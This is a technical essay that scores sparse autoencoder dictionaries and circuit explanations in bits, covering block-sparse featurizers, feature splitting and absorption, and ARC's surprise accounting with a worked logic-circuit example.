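A tolerance saves bits if much of the residual has no effect on anything, but squared error is an imperfect guide to what can be left out. Bloom's SAE for layer 3 of GPT-2 explains 97% of the variance, and the one for layer 8 explains less than 93%. Yet GPT-2 predicts text slightly worse with the rebuilt activations from layer 3, with a loss of 3.48 compared with 3.45 for layer 8 and about 3.3 with the original activations. (Loss here is the average of the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next token.) A scorer who sets a limit on loss could therefore reject the layer 3 SAE and accept the layer 8 one, even though a limit on squared error would favor layer 3.

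An increase in loss of 0.15 nats is about 0.2 bits per token of text. These bits are for predicting text, while the 1,405 bits are for describing activations. Adding the two would almost completely hide the damage to the predictions, because 0.2 is so small next to 1,405. It makes more sense to set a limit on the loss that every SAE has to meet and then compare their description lengths.

The tolerances for DINOv3 were 20% of the variance for classifying images and dividing them into regions, and 10% for estimating depth. They came from *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute an answer from a weighted sum of activations. Fel and colleagues trained the probes on the original activations, froze them, and then fed them activations rounded with 13 different step sizes.

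Halving the tolerance adds half a bit for each number that has to be sent more accurately. Going from 20% to 10% for all 768 numbers would add 384 bits, so the choice of task can matter as much as the choice of dictionary.

These tolerances may not carry over to an SAE. Rounding spreads small errors across all the coordinates, while an SAE may lose one concept completely, so two reconstructions with the same squared error could affect a probe very differently. It would be safer to run the frozen probes on the SAE's own reconstructions and measure how much worse they perform.

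### Four costs for blocks of directions

Fel and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, call their dictionaries of blocks *block-sparse featurizers*. The description length has four parts.

| Part | Bits per activation |
|---|---|
| Which k of the G blocks are active | log2 of the number of ways to choose k blocks from G |
| Coordinates inside the active blocks | about ½ log2(variance / tolerance) for each coordinate |
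| Residual | the same formula, for each of the 768 directions |
| Dictionary | ½ log2 N for each free number, divided by N tokens |

A coordinate's bits are calculated from its variance while its block is active, then weighted by how often the block is active, so a block active on 1% of tokens contributes 1% of its coordinates' bits to the total. The residual's variances come from held-out activations. In the dictionary, a block of b directions has b × (768 − b) free numbers, slightly fewer than the number of entries in the block, because rotating the directions within the space they span doesn't change what the block can represent.

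Blocks save bits in the first part, which names the active directions. Picking 16 of 8,192 blocks of four directions takes about 164 bits, while picking 64 of 32,768 individual directions in an SAE takes about 664. But the SAE can combine any 64 directions, while the blocks only allow directions to be active in groups of four.

But this saving doesn't explain the shape of the published results, because Fel and colleagues plot description length against block size while keeping the number of blocks and the number active the same. Identifying 16 active items out of 8,192 takes 164 bits whether the items are blocks or single directions. Along each curve, bigger blocks leave a smaller residual but need more coordinates. In the Grassmannian design, where the directions in each block are perpendicular, the smaller residual saved more bits than the extra coordinates added at a tolerance of 20%,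 so blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every size and sparsity tested.

So the best block dictionary in the sweep also had a shorter description than the best single-direction dictionary. However, the single-direction dictionaries never had more than 32,768 directions or 64 active at once, while some block dictionaries had over 100,000 directions and others had 384 active coordinates. Fel and colleagues found that blocks improved reconstruction less as the dictionary grew, so a larger SAE might have closed part of the gap. In the single-direction version of the Grassmannian design, the encoder has to use the same directions as the decoder, a restriction that most SAEs don't have. The design with a free decoder and encoder had its minimum closer to single directions.

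The number of bits per patch needed for the dictionary also depends on the amount of data. DINOv3 divides each image into 196 patches, each with its own activations. With a million images, a dictionary of 32,768 blocks of four directions takes about 7 bits per patch, compared with 2 for the same number of single directions. With 10,000 images, it takes 534 bits compared with 134, so the blocks would have to save 400 bits per patch elsewhere to make up the difference. The paper doesn't give the value of N it used. It also doesn't report how many bits the activations would take without a dictionary, so the results rank dictionaries against each other but don't show a net saving.

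### When the ranking depends on the residual code

The usual formula for the residual assigns no bits to directions in which the error is already below the tolerance. Fel and colleagues instead use a smoother formula, ½ log2(1 + variance/tolerance), because it makes the best block size less sensitive to small changes in the tolerance. The two formulas give nearly the same result when the variance is large. When the variance equals the tolerance, the usual formula gives zero and the smooth one gives half a bit, which is enough to halve an error that was already acceptable. If the variance equaled the tolerance in all 768 directions, the smooth formula would add 384 bits.

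A constructed example shows that this can change the result. Take one dictionary of 8,192 single directions and another of 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 active in each. Suppose the single directions explain 80% of the variance and the blocks explain 90%, the active directions are perpendicular and share the explained variance equally, and the error is spread evenly. Leaving out the dictionaries themselves, the totals are:

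| Tolerance | Residual formula | Single directions | Blocks of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Usual | 224 | 348 |
| 20% | Smooth | 608 | 573 |
| 10% | Usual | 616 | 380 |
| 10% | Smooth | 841 | 764 |
| 5% | Usual | 1,008 | 796 |
| 5% | Smooth | 1,132 | 1,021 |

At a tolerance of 20%, the blocks score better than the single directions under the smooth formula but worse under the usual one. Both dictionaries meet this tolerance, so the usual formula ignores the blocks' smaller residual but still counts the 48 extra coordinates they need. At the stricter tolerances, the single directions leave an error that the sender has to correct, and the blocks score better under both formulas.

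The comparison that the blocks lose in the top row is partly unfair, because a scorer could use fewer blocks. If eight active blocks were enough to explain 80% of the variance, they would take about 194 bits and win again. This is why Ayonrinde and colleagues adjust each SAE to the tolerance before comparing description lengths.

Fel and colleagues also tried tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, and report that blocks still gave shorter descriptions. This is reassuring about stricter tolerances, but all of these results use the smooth formula, and the headline result is at 20%, where the choice of formula is most likely to matter. Real residuals are uneven, so some directions would exceed the tolerance and take bits under either formula, which should bring the two rankings closer together. Still, the curves would be easy to recompute with the usual formula, and I would put more weight on the result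 if the ranking stayed the same.

### How many directions a concept uses

A block doesn't have to use all its directions. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, measures how many directions a block uses by its *stable rank*, which is usually defined as the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if a block varies along a single direction, and equals the block size if it varies equally along all of them. Over 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, the average was between 2 and 4, and even in blocks of 16 directions the stable rank rarely exceeded 4.

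The average is close to 3, which fits well with the block sizes that gave the shortest descriptions. But the same paper also measures *effective rank*, the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy as the block's mix of strong and weak ones. For two of the three designs, it was about 10 in blocks of 16. Both numbers can be right. If a third of a block's variance is along one direction and the rest is spread evenly over the other 15, its stable rank is 3 and its effective rank is 11.5. So the typical concept may have a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones may not be worth the bits they use at a tolerance of 20%.

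Some of the evidence for blocks doesn't depend on counting bits. Fel and colleagues made artificial activations by adding points from known shapes, four at a time. Half of the 128 shapes were line segments and the rest were curved, such as circles and spheres. On average, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution. An ordinary SAE explained about 53%, even when it could use as many directions as the shape needed. This test favours blocks because the data follow the same assumptions as the method.

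The tests on real networks are less clear-cut but more informative. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, earlier researchers had found separate neurons that detect curves at different orientations. A single block of 16 directions responded to curves at every orientation, and its coordinates tracked the angle. For DINOv3, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun around them, and found a block in the network whose strength tracked the scene's known brightness.

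Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language or video poorly if applied directly, because features there may be organised differently, for instance in hierarchies or over time.

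## Deciding whether to split or nest features

A larger dictionary adds features for concepts that a smaller one misses, but it also replaces some broad features with several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. In 2023, for example, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text characters, that became three features in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Some splits draw a useful distinction like this one, but others produce dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. L0 can't distinguish the two kinds of split because it can improve with both.

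### Two features or three

Ayonrinde and colleagues study the choice in a small model. Two concepts, A and B, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a feature for each and adds them when both are present. The other has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, so at most one is active at a time. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together.

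Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. A feature active on 10% of tokens takes 0.469 bits per token, so one feature for A and one for B take 0.938. The split dictionary has a feature for A and B together, which is active on 1% of tokens and takes 0.081 bits. Its features for A alone and B alone are each active on 9% of tokens and take 0.436 bits each, for a total of 0.954. Splitting therefore lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 active features per token but increases the number of bits.

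| A and B together on | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If A and B occur together on 8% of tokens, splitting is clearly better. The two-feature total stays at 0.938 because the scorer codes each feature separately.

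The dictionary whose features are closer to independent has the shorter code. Both dictionaries describe the same four situations (A, B, both or neither), so the entropy of those four is a lower limit on the length of both codes. When A and B are independent, the entropy is 0.938 bits and the two-feature code reaches it. The three-feature code uses 0.016 bits more because it encodes each feature separately, even though only one can be active at once. When A and B occur together on 8% of tokens, the entropy is 0.680 bits. The three-feature code exceeds this by 0.005 bits and the two-feature code by 0.258.

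The break-even point of about 2.5% is roughly two and a half times as often as chance. For rarer features the ratio approaches 2.7, which turns out to be a low bar. The features in the GPT-2 SAE are active on 0.26% of tokens on average. For two such features, splitting starts to save bits once B is present on about 0.7% of the tokens that have A. If B is present on 5% of them, splitting saves about 113,000 bits over 300 million tokens, and the extra dictionary entry takes only 6,144. So the bit count probably does much less to discourage splitting in a real SAE than the example with 10% suggests. (This assumes features that are only on or off. If their strengths vary, a merged feature is accurate only when the strengths of A and B rise and fall together.)

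The condition is stricter when the dictionary can't grow. Mencattini and colleagues consider a case where a merged feature must replace the feature for B. With three concepts and two features, both of which may be active, the replacement lowers the reconstruction error only if A is present on more than half of the tokens that have B.

### When one concept contains another

Every bird is an animal, so a feature for "bird" is nested inside one for "animal". Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals and 4% concern birds. An SAE trained for a low L0 would learn one feature for birds and another for all other animals. Each animal token activates exactly one of these features, so L0 is 0.10, and encoding them takes 0.570 bits per token.

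Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending "animal" first, and "bird" only if "animal" is active. Sending "animal" takes 0.469 bits per token. Sending "bird" takes 0.971 bits, but only on the tenth of tokens where "animal" is active, so the average total is 0.566 bits per token. L0 rises to 0.14, because both features are active for birds. The paper's formula for this L0 adds the probability of "animal" to the probability of "bird" given "animal", which gives 0.50. That can't be right, because at most two features are active on 10% of tokens, so L0 can't exceed 0.2. The formula should multiply the second probability by the probability of "animal" before adding it.

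The nested code always takes fewer bits for on-off features, as the paper says, but here it saves less than 0.004 bits per token, or 0.6%. The saving shrinks quickly as features get rarer. If all 25,000 features of the GPT-2 SAE formed pairs like "bird" and "other animal", and all were equally active, nesting would save about 0.12 of the 1,405 bits per token.

Sending strengths can easily cancel this saving. The nested dictionary has two active features for each bird, so it sends two strengths, while the separate features need one. At 7 bits per strength, that adds 0.28 bits per token, nearly eighty times the saving.

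An ordinary dictionary that has both "animal" and "bird" and codes them separately takes 0.711 bits, much more than the nested code. But few people would score an ordinary SAE with a nested code. Under the usual separate coding, the dictionary with an intact "animal" feature scores worse than the one with only "bird" and "other animal", so here the bit count leads to the same choice as L0.

### Choosing a width

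Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that there is a single right dictionary size. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so they captured something it had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure" with no counterpart in the SAE with 768.

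Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the one with 49,152 features, to break each entry into simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. They conclude that no width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several widths for each task.

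They didn't compare the SAEs in bits, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. In the table, the active features take L0 × (7 + log2 D) bits. The table also includes the bits each SAE saves by leaving a smaller residual than the narrowest one. This assumes, as before, that the sender must transmit the residual and that it shrinks equally in all 768 directions. The last column also subtracts the extra bits for the dictionary, spread over the 300 million training tokens.

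| Features in dictionary | L0 | Bits for active features | Bits saved on the residual | Net saving over the narrowest SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 584 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 788 | 202 | −3 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 904 | 345 | 25 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 926 | 396 | 54 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 958 | 449 | 74 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1,035 | 482 | 28 |

The SAE with 49,152 features gives the shortest description, although the largest SAE has the lowest reconstruction error. This ranking depends on the tolerance, because if the narrowest SAE were already accurate enough, it would need no residual and its description would be the shortest, at 584 bits. Leask and colleagues also used the same sparsity penalty at every width, so a better-tuned SAE at another width might change the ranking. They broke the features of the 49,152-feature SAE into simpler parts, so the width that gives the shortest description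 isn't necessarily one where each feature stands for a single concept.

### Two explanations of the same activation

Ayonrinde points out a related problem even within one dictionary. A dictionary has many more entries than the activations have dimensions, so different combinations of features can add up to the same activation.

Suppose one dictionary entry, f3, equals f2 − 3f1. An activation equal to f1 + f2 then also equals 4f1 + f3. Both descriptions use two features and reconstruct the activation perfectly, so L0 and reconstruction error don't distinguish them. But a reader would see the label of f2 in one and of f3 in the other. The SAE's encoder outputs one combination, but a different encoder for the same dictionary could output another. Ayonrinde sees no principled reason to prefer the existing encoder's choice.

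One proposal is to choose the combination of features that takes the fewest bits in total. Suppose that when f1 is active, it has strength 1 a quarter of the time and strength 4 only once in 64. Sending strength 1 then takes 2 bits, and sending strength 4 takes 6. Unless f3 is much more common than f2, the description using f2 is shorter. The same principle applies to choosing between dictionaries.

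Ayonrinde found a real example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Three features in an SAE with about 16,000 features approximately fit the pattern, but with a multiplier of 0.01 instead of 3. The automatically written labels for one combination were all about symbols, while the labels for the other included one about expressing inability.

The example is weaker than the argument. With a multiplier of 0.01, f2 and f3 point in almost the same direction, and the strength of f1 changes only from 1 to 1.01. Rounding to 7 bits would probably remove that difference, so which description is shorter would depend only on the frequencies of f2 and f3. The example looks more like two near-duplicate features with different labels. Ayonrinde doesn't expect the problem to make much difference to people who use SAEs. The shortest combination also may not correspond to what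 the network is doing.

### Absorption and nested dictionaries

A dictionary with one feature for birds and another for all other animals has no feature that detects animals in general. In *feature absorption*, a broad feature remains but stops responding to cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for words starting with E might be active on all of them except "elephant", which has its own feature. Anyone who relied on the broad feature would miss the exceptions.

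The usual training objective encourages absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives a proof that, for two nested features, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting the reconstruction. It also cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a more general reason. Training reliably recovers a feature if switching it off leaves the others free to take any of their usual values. Nested concepts fail this condition because "bird" cannot be active when "animal" is off.

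In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when a different kind of merging is worthwhile, in which one parent feature for "fruit" replaces child features for "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose each active feature adds a penalty λ, and using the parent in place of k active children leaves a squared error of α² for each child. The total is then kλ with the children and λ + kα² with the parent, so the parent gives the lower total once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). On synthetic data, this formula predicted the switch from children to parent to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. However, the experimenter chooses λ, so this is a comparison of penalties rather than code lengths.

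*Matryoshka SAEs* change the training objective to protect broad features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on for larger sets. Because the early features had to work without the later ones, a broad feature couldn't rely on a later, narrower one to cover some of its cases. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature to detect a word's first letter where the ordinary one needed three, but it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

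This is a large improvement in absorption for a small loss of accuracy, but it would probably increase the total number of bits. Both SAEs have the same dictionary size and L0, so the simple formula gives 920 bits per token for each. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per token at each layer, so if the residual has to be sent, the missing 2% of variance adds about 115 bits (57 to 172, given the rounding). A code that used the nesting could recover some of this. In the animal example, such a code saved 0.145 bits compared with coding "animal" and "bird" separately, or about one bit per active feature. At that rate, it would save about 40 bits at this L0, and more if the broad features were rarer.

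Neither Bussmann and colleagues nor Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, measured description length. *Tree SAE* did not do so even though it cites Ayonrinde and colleagues and its design is well suited to a nested code. Each feature can have a parent, and it can be active only when the parent is. On GPT-2, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and reconstructed the activations more accurately, though many of their features were never active. Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries in bits, but their dictionaries had blocks of directions rather than nested features.

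The absorption score did about as well as chance when Mencattini and colleagues tested how well common measures track mixed concepts. Absorption and mixing aren't quite the same thing, so this doesn't refute the absorption results, but it is a reason to want evidence from other measures too.

Measuring bits also wouldn't settle whether a hierarchy makes sense. Cao and colleagues found a feature for times and dates, active on words like "today" and "morning", with an apparent child that was active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was weakly active on those words too, so the pair passed the usual test for a hierarchy. A nested code would save bits on this pair just as it does on "animal" and "bird", because the saving depends only on when the features are active. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second test, which requires the parent's and child's directions to both align with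 the direction that best identifies the child's concept.

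## Scoring an explanation of a circuit by surprise accounting

A dictionary of features describes what a network represents, but not how the network computes its output or why the output has a particular property. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wanted a way to score explanations of how and why. Jacob Hilton proposed one in June 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

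### Assuming no structure until someone points it out

A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts could interact, even if most of those interactions make no difference in practice. ARC doubts that such proofs are feasible for large networks, so it looks for *heuristic explanations* instead. These give a best estimate that assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0s, but treating the digits as random gives an estimate of 1/10. Unlike a proof, this estimate may change if someone finds a pattern in the digits.

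Interpretability researchers already reason like this. When an early curve-detecting neuron in an image model has suitable connections to a later one, they conclude that the first helps activate the second, without proving that no other neuron cancels its effect.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small numerical example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any of the twenty digits are computed, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. Computing the first digit, a 5, raises the estimate to 90.5, and computing the second, a 4, brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

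*Surprise accounting* scores an explanation of this kind by a simple formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The two terms are the explanation cost and the remaining cost. A stated fact adds log2(1/p) bits to the explanation cost, where p is the probability that it would have been true by chance. Hilton originally described the first term as the number of times the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. He later agreed with a reader that counting the things that have to be true of the circuit is clearer. A fact that follows from others already stated adds nothing.

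Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) described an earlier version in an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They suggested scoring an argument by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the behaviour, minus the argument's length. This treats every step as equally surprising, which they thought was too crude to use without changes.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has 8 inputs and 15 AND or OR gates. The top half takes the inputs in pairs and combines them through layers of four, two and one gates. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same 8 inputs, and the fifteenth gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Each of the 30 wires into these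 gates may have a NOT gate on it.

The arrangement of gates looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, we treat TRUE and FALSE as equally likely for each output, so each output carries one bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR. It could equally well have been an AND, so stating this takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each output now takes log2(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. All 256 outputs take 106.25 bits, and the 1 bit for the explanation brings the total to 107.25.

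The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, so there are 15 pairs in all. In the 8 pairs next to the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other 7, either both wires have one or neither does. The pattern had an even chance of holding for each pair, so it adds 15 bits of surprise in total.

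How much they save depends on how often the two halves disagree. We write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1, and define c as the average product of two corresponding signals. Next to the inputs, the signals are always opposite, so c is −1. We haven't yet identified a pattern in the AND and OR gates, so for now we treat them as random.

ARC states that c halves at every layer and leaves the exact argument to the reader. It takes only a few lines. A gate with inputs a and b outputs

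(a + b + s − s·ab)/2,

where s is +1 for an OR and −1 for an AND. Its counterpart has inputs a′ and b′ and a type s′, and its output has the same form. If we multiply the two outputs together and average, every term containing s or s′ averages to zero because the gate types are random. The terms ab′ and ba′ also average to zero because they combine signals from different inputs. That leaves (aa′ + bb′)/4, which averages c/2. A NOT gate on both wires of a pair reverses both signals, so it doesn't change their product.

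So c goes from −1 to −1/2, −1/4 and finally −1/8 at the last gate. An OR outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which has probability (1 + c)/4, or 0.21875. The probability of TRUE is 0.78125. Each output now takes 0.356 bits, and all 256 take 91.17 bits.

The last pattern is in the gate types. In all 7 pairs of gates, where the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa, so this pattern costs 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, swapping AND with OR and negating the inputs negates the output, so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. For any input, one half is TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

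| Facts stated | Explanation cost | Remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

### A step that saves almost nothing

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it is hardly worth doing on its own. But the last step, which takes 7 bits and saves 91, depends on this pattern.

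We can check this by taking the steps in a different order. Suppose the explainer states the final OR gate and the pattern of AND and OR gates, but not the pattern of NOT gates. The NOT gates then count as random, which destroys any correlation between two corresponding signals. The inputs to the final gate are uncorrelated, so 106.25 bits remain and the total rises to 114.25 bits. In this order, stating the AND and OR pattern raises the total by 7 bits, and adding the NOT pattern afterwards saves all 106.25.

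So the NOT pattern gets credit for either 15 bits or 106, depending on when the explainer mentions it. Scoring whole explanations is therefore safer than giving each fact its own share of the saving. The dependence between facts could also make good explanations hard to find. ARC hoped to search for them automatically by adjusting a general explanation in small steps to reduce its total surprise. A search that tried one fact at a time could easily discard both patterns here, because without the other, each saves little or even adds to the total.

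### Knowing when to stop looking

An explanation with a low total might still be incomplete. ARC's test compares the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

We know the amount of selection in this circuit because Hilton described how he built it. He chose the 7 gates and 14 wires of the top half at random, copied and negated them using De Morgan's laws to make the bottom half, and joined the halves with an OR gate. Mirroring the top half fixed 7 gates and 14 wires that would otherwise have been random. Using an OR at the end, and treating the two wires into it alike, fixed two more choices. That makes 23 bits of selection, the same as the explanation's total. Hilton concluded that there was no more structure to exploit, unless the construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern had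 arisen by chance.

He may be right about the structure, but an explanation that uses less of it takes fewer bits. The mirror pattern guarantees that exactly one half of the circuit is TRUE on every input, while the OR gate outputs TRUE as long as at least one half is TRUE.

Two corresponding gates, one with inputs a and b and the other with NOT a and NOT b, can both output FALSE only if both are ANDs. If one is an AND and the other an OR, exactly one outputs TRUE, and if both are ORs, at least one does, which is just as good. (If the outputs pass through an odd number of NOT gates on their way to the final gate, only two ORs can fail.) So the explainer only needs to state that none of the 7 pairs is the failing kind, rather than that every pair consists of opposite types. Three quarters of random pairs meet this weaker condition, so stating it takes 0.415 bits per pair instead of 1. The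 total falls from 23 bits to 18.9, and the explanation still shows that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

The explainer can also use De Morgan's laws to move every NOT gate back to the inputs before comparing the halves. The explainer then doesn't need to state anything about the 7 later pairs of wires. The final OR adds 1 bit, the 8 pairs of opposite inputs add 8, and the gates add 2.9, for a total of 11.9 bits.

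The test failed to rule these explanations out because Hilton selected for more than the behaviour. We can calculate how common the behaviour is among random circuits of this shape. With the NOT gates moved back to the inputs, let p be the probability that two corresponding signals are never both FALSE. At the inputs, p is 1/2. One layer later, there are four equally likely combinations of gates:

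- Two ORs work if at least one of their two pairs of inputs works, which has probability 2p − p².
- An OR and an AND, which can occur in two ways, work only if both pairs of inputs do, which has probability p².
- Two ANDs never work.

The average is (2p + p²)/4, so p falls from 0.5 to 0.313, then 0.181, then 0.098. The final gate is an OR half the time, so 4.9% of these circuits always output TRUE. Hilton could have drawn random circuits until he found one, which would have taken about twenty attempts, or only 4.3 bits of selection. The match between 23 and 23 shows that the mirror pattern accounts for how he built the circuit, but not that it explains the output in the fewest bits.

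The figure of 4.3 bits also raises a question about the baseline. A fact that guarantees the behaviour can't be more probable than the behaviour itself, so its surprise must be at least 4.3 bits. If the baseline were the surprise of the behaviour among random circuits, every explanation in the table would add more bits than it saved. The baseline is 256 bits only because it treats the outputs as separate coin tosses, although all 256 come from the same circuit.

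ARC can defend this baseline, since a heuristic explanation is supposed to assume independence until someone points out a connection. But the calculation above points out a connection, and it leaves only 4.3 bits of surprise while stating nothing about this circuit beyond its shape. Its total surprise is lower than the mirror pattern's, yet someone who wanted to know why *this* circuit always outputs TRUE would still find the mirror pattern more useful.

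### When a lookup table is good enough

A network may have memorised some facts without learning any rule that connects them. ARC says that explaining the network's behaviour by how it generalizes may give lower total surprise than a lookup table, but if no such explanation exists, the lookup table is good enough.

Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is the same as with no explanation. Training had to select one set of answers from 2^1,000 possibilities, which is also 1,000 bits. Because the two amounts match, the stopping test gives no reason to expect a better explanation.

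A check of all 256 cases is a lookup table for the Boolean circuit. This proves that the output is always TRUE, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* calls this kind of proof a bad explanation. Each step seems to work out by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the behaviour it is meant to explain.

A table can be worse than no explanation. The twenty digits of the square roots add up to 78, compared with an earlier estimate of 90. If the digits are random, their sum has a standard deviation of about 13, so 78 is unremarkable. The probability of getting exactly 78 is about 2%, which is 5.6 bits of surprise. Computing all twenty digits would remove this surprise, but it would take 66 bits, at 3.3 bits per digit. ARC makes a similar point about cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that ARC expects no explanation to do better than treating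 the output as random.

Christiano and colleagues see surprise accounting as a partial answer to cherry-picking. Someone could push up an estimate of a sum by computing only its positive terms. The method penalizes an argument for each computation in it, so it favours short arguments over long lists of computed terms. This would help in searching for good arguments, but it wouldn't prevent an estimator from being misled by a cherry-picked argument it had already been given.

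### Why an OR gate costs one bit

A reader of the forum version asked why stating that the final gate is an OR takes only 1 bit. Hilton replied that this figure comes from a "somewhat arbitrary" choice to consider only AND and OR gates. The number of bits needed to state a fact depends on the *reference class*, which is the set of alternatives and their probabilities. Here, it contains every circuit of the same shape, with each gate equally likely to be an AND or an OR and each wire equally likely to have or lack a NOT gate.

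The reader also pointed out that the explainer has to say which gate they mean. Picking one gate out of 15 takes log2 15, or 3.9 bits, which raises the total for the final OR from 1 bit to 4.9. ARC could reply that the final gate is an obvious place to look, so the explainer doesn't need to specify it. But then someone has to decide which places are obvious, preferably before seeing the circuit.

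The explainer also has to describe the patterns. For the one in the NOT gates, this means telling the receiver which wires to compare and that the pairs next to the inputs follow a different rule from the rest. ARC counts the 15 facts but not the form of the pattern. In the earlier example of a thousand observations, picking the form "every k-th item" from a list of about 500 took 9 bits. At that rate, the final OR gate and the two patterns would take another 27 bits, bringing the full explanation to 50.

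The reference class could also allow more types of gate, since AND and OR are only two of the 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs. If all 16 are equally likely, the final OR adds 4 bits. For each of the other 7 pairs, the bottom gate must be the one type out of 16 that mirrors the top gate, which also adds 4 bits. The total becomes 4 + 15 + 28, or 47 bits.

| Pricing | Final OR gate only | Full mirror pattern |
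|---|---|---|
| ARC's prices | 107.2 | 23 |
| Adding 3.9 bits to identify the final gate | 111.2 | 26.9 |
| Adding 9 bits for the form of each fact or pattern | 116.2 | 50 |
| Allowing all 16 types of gate | 110.2 | 47 |

The full explanation comes out well ahead under all of these ways of counting bits, and it would still be ahead if describing the two patterns took 84 extra bits in total. The NOT pattern saves only 0.08 bits net under ARC's count, so any realistic number of bits for describing it turns that saving into a loss. With 16 types of gate, it saves nothing until the explainer adds the pattern of gate types, because two gates chosen at random from all 16 have uncorrelated outputs whatever their inputs.

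Whether an explanation saves bits also depends on how much behaviour has been observed. If someone has tried only 20 of the 256 inputs and seen TRUE each time, the outputs take 20 bits with no explanation, which is less than the 23 bits for the full explanation. Stating only the final OR gate gives a total of 9.3 bits. The full explanation gives a lower total than no explanation once 24 inputs have been tried, and a lower total than the final OR gate alone once 54 have.

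When a network has too many possible inputs to check, we can observe its behaviour only on a sample. Hilton suggested finding the best explanation of the sample and using it to predict the network's behaviour on the other inputs. He thought the 23-bit explanation was probably still the best one for the weaker claim that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. That seems right if the alternatives are the ones in his post, because the weaker claim still takes about 241 bits with no explanation. The mirror pattern would then show that the output is TRUE on the remaining 1% too.

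### A constant that can be too large to ignore

Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints some data, by at most a constant. The same holds for reference classes if the explainer can switch between them. An explainer who starts from the class with 16 types of gate could first announce that this circuit uses only two of them, AND and OR. There are 120 ways to choose two types out of 16, so the announcement takes 6.9 bits. The rest is counted as ARC counts it, and the total is 29.9 bits instead of 47. The announcement would still take 6.9 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

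Seven bits hardly matter next to a saving of more than 200, but they are decisive when two explanations differ by 0.08 bits, or when there are only 20 observations. Someone would also have to list the reference classes and decide how many bits it takes to choose each one, so an arbitrary choice would remain.

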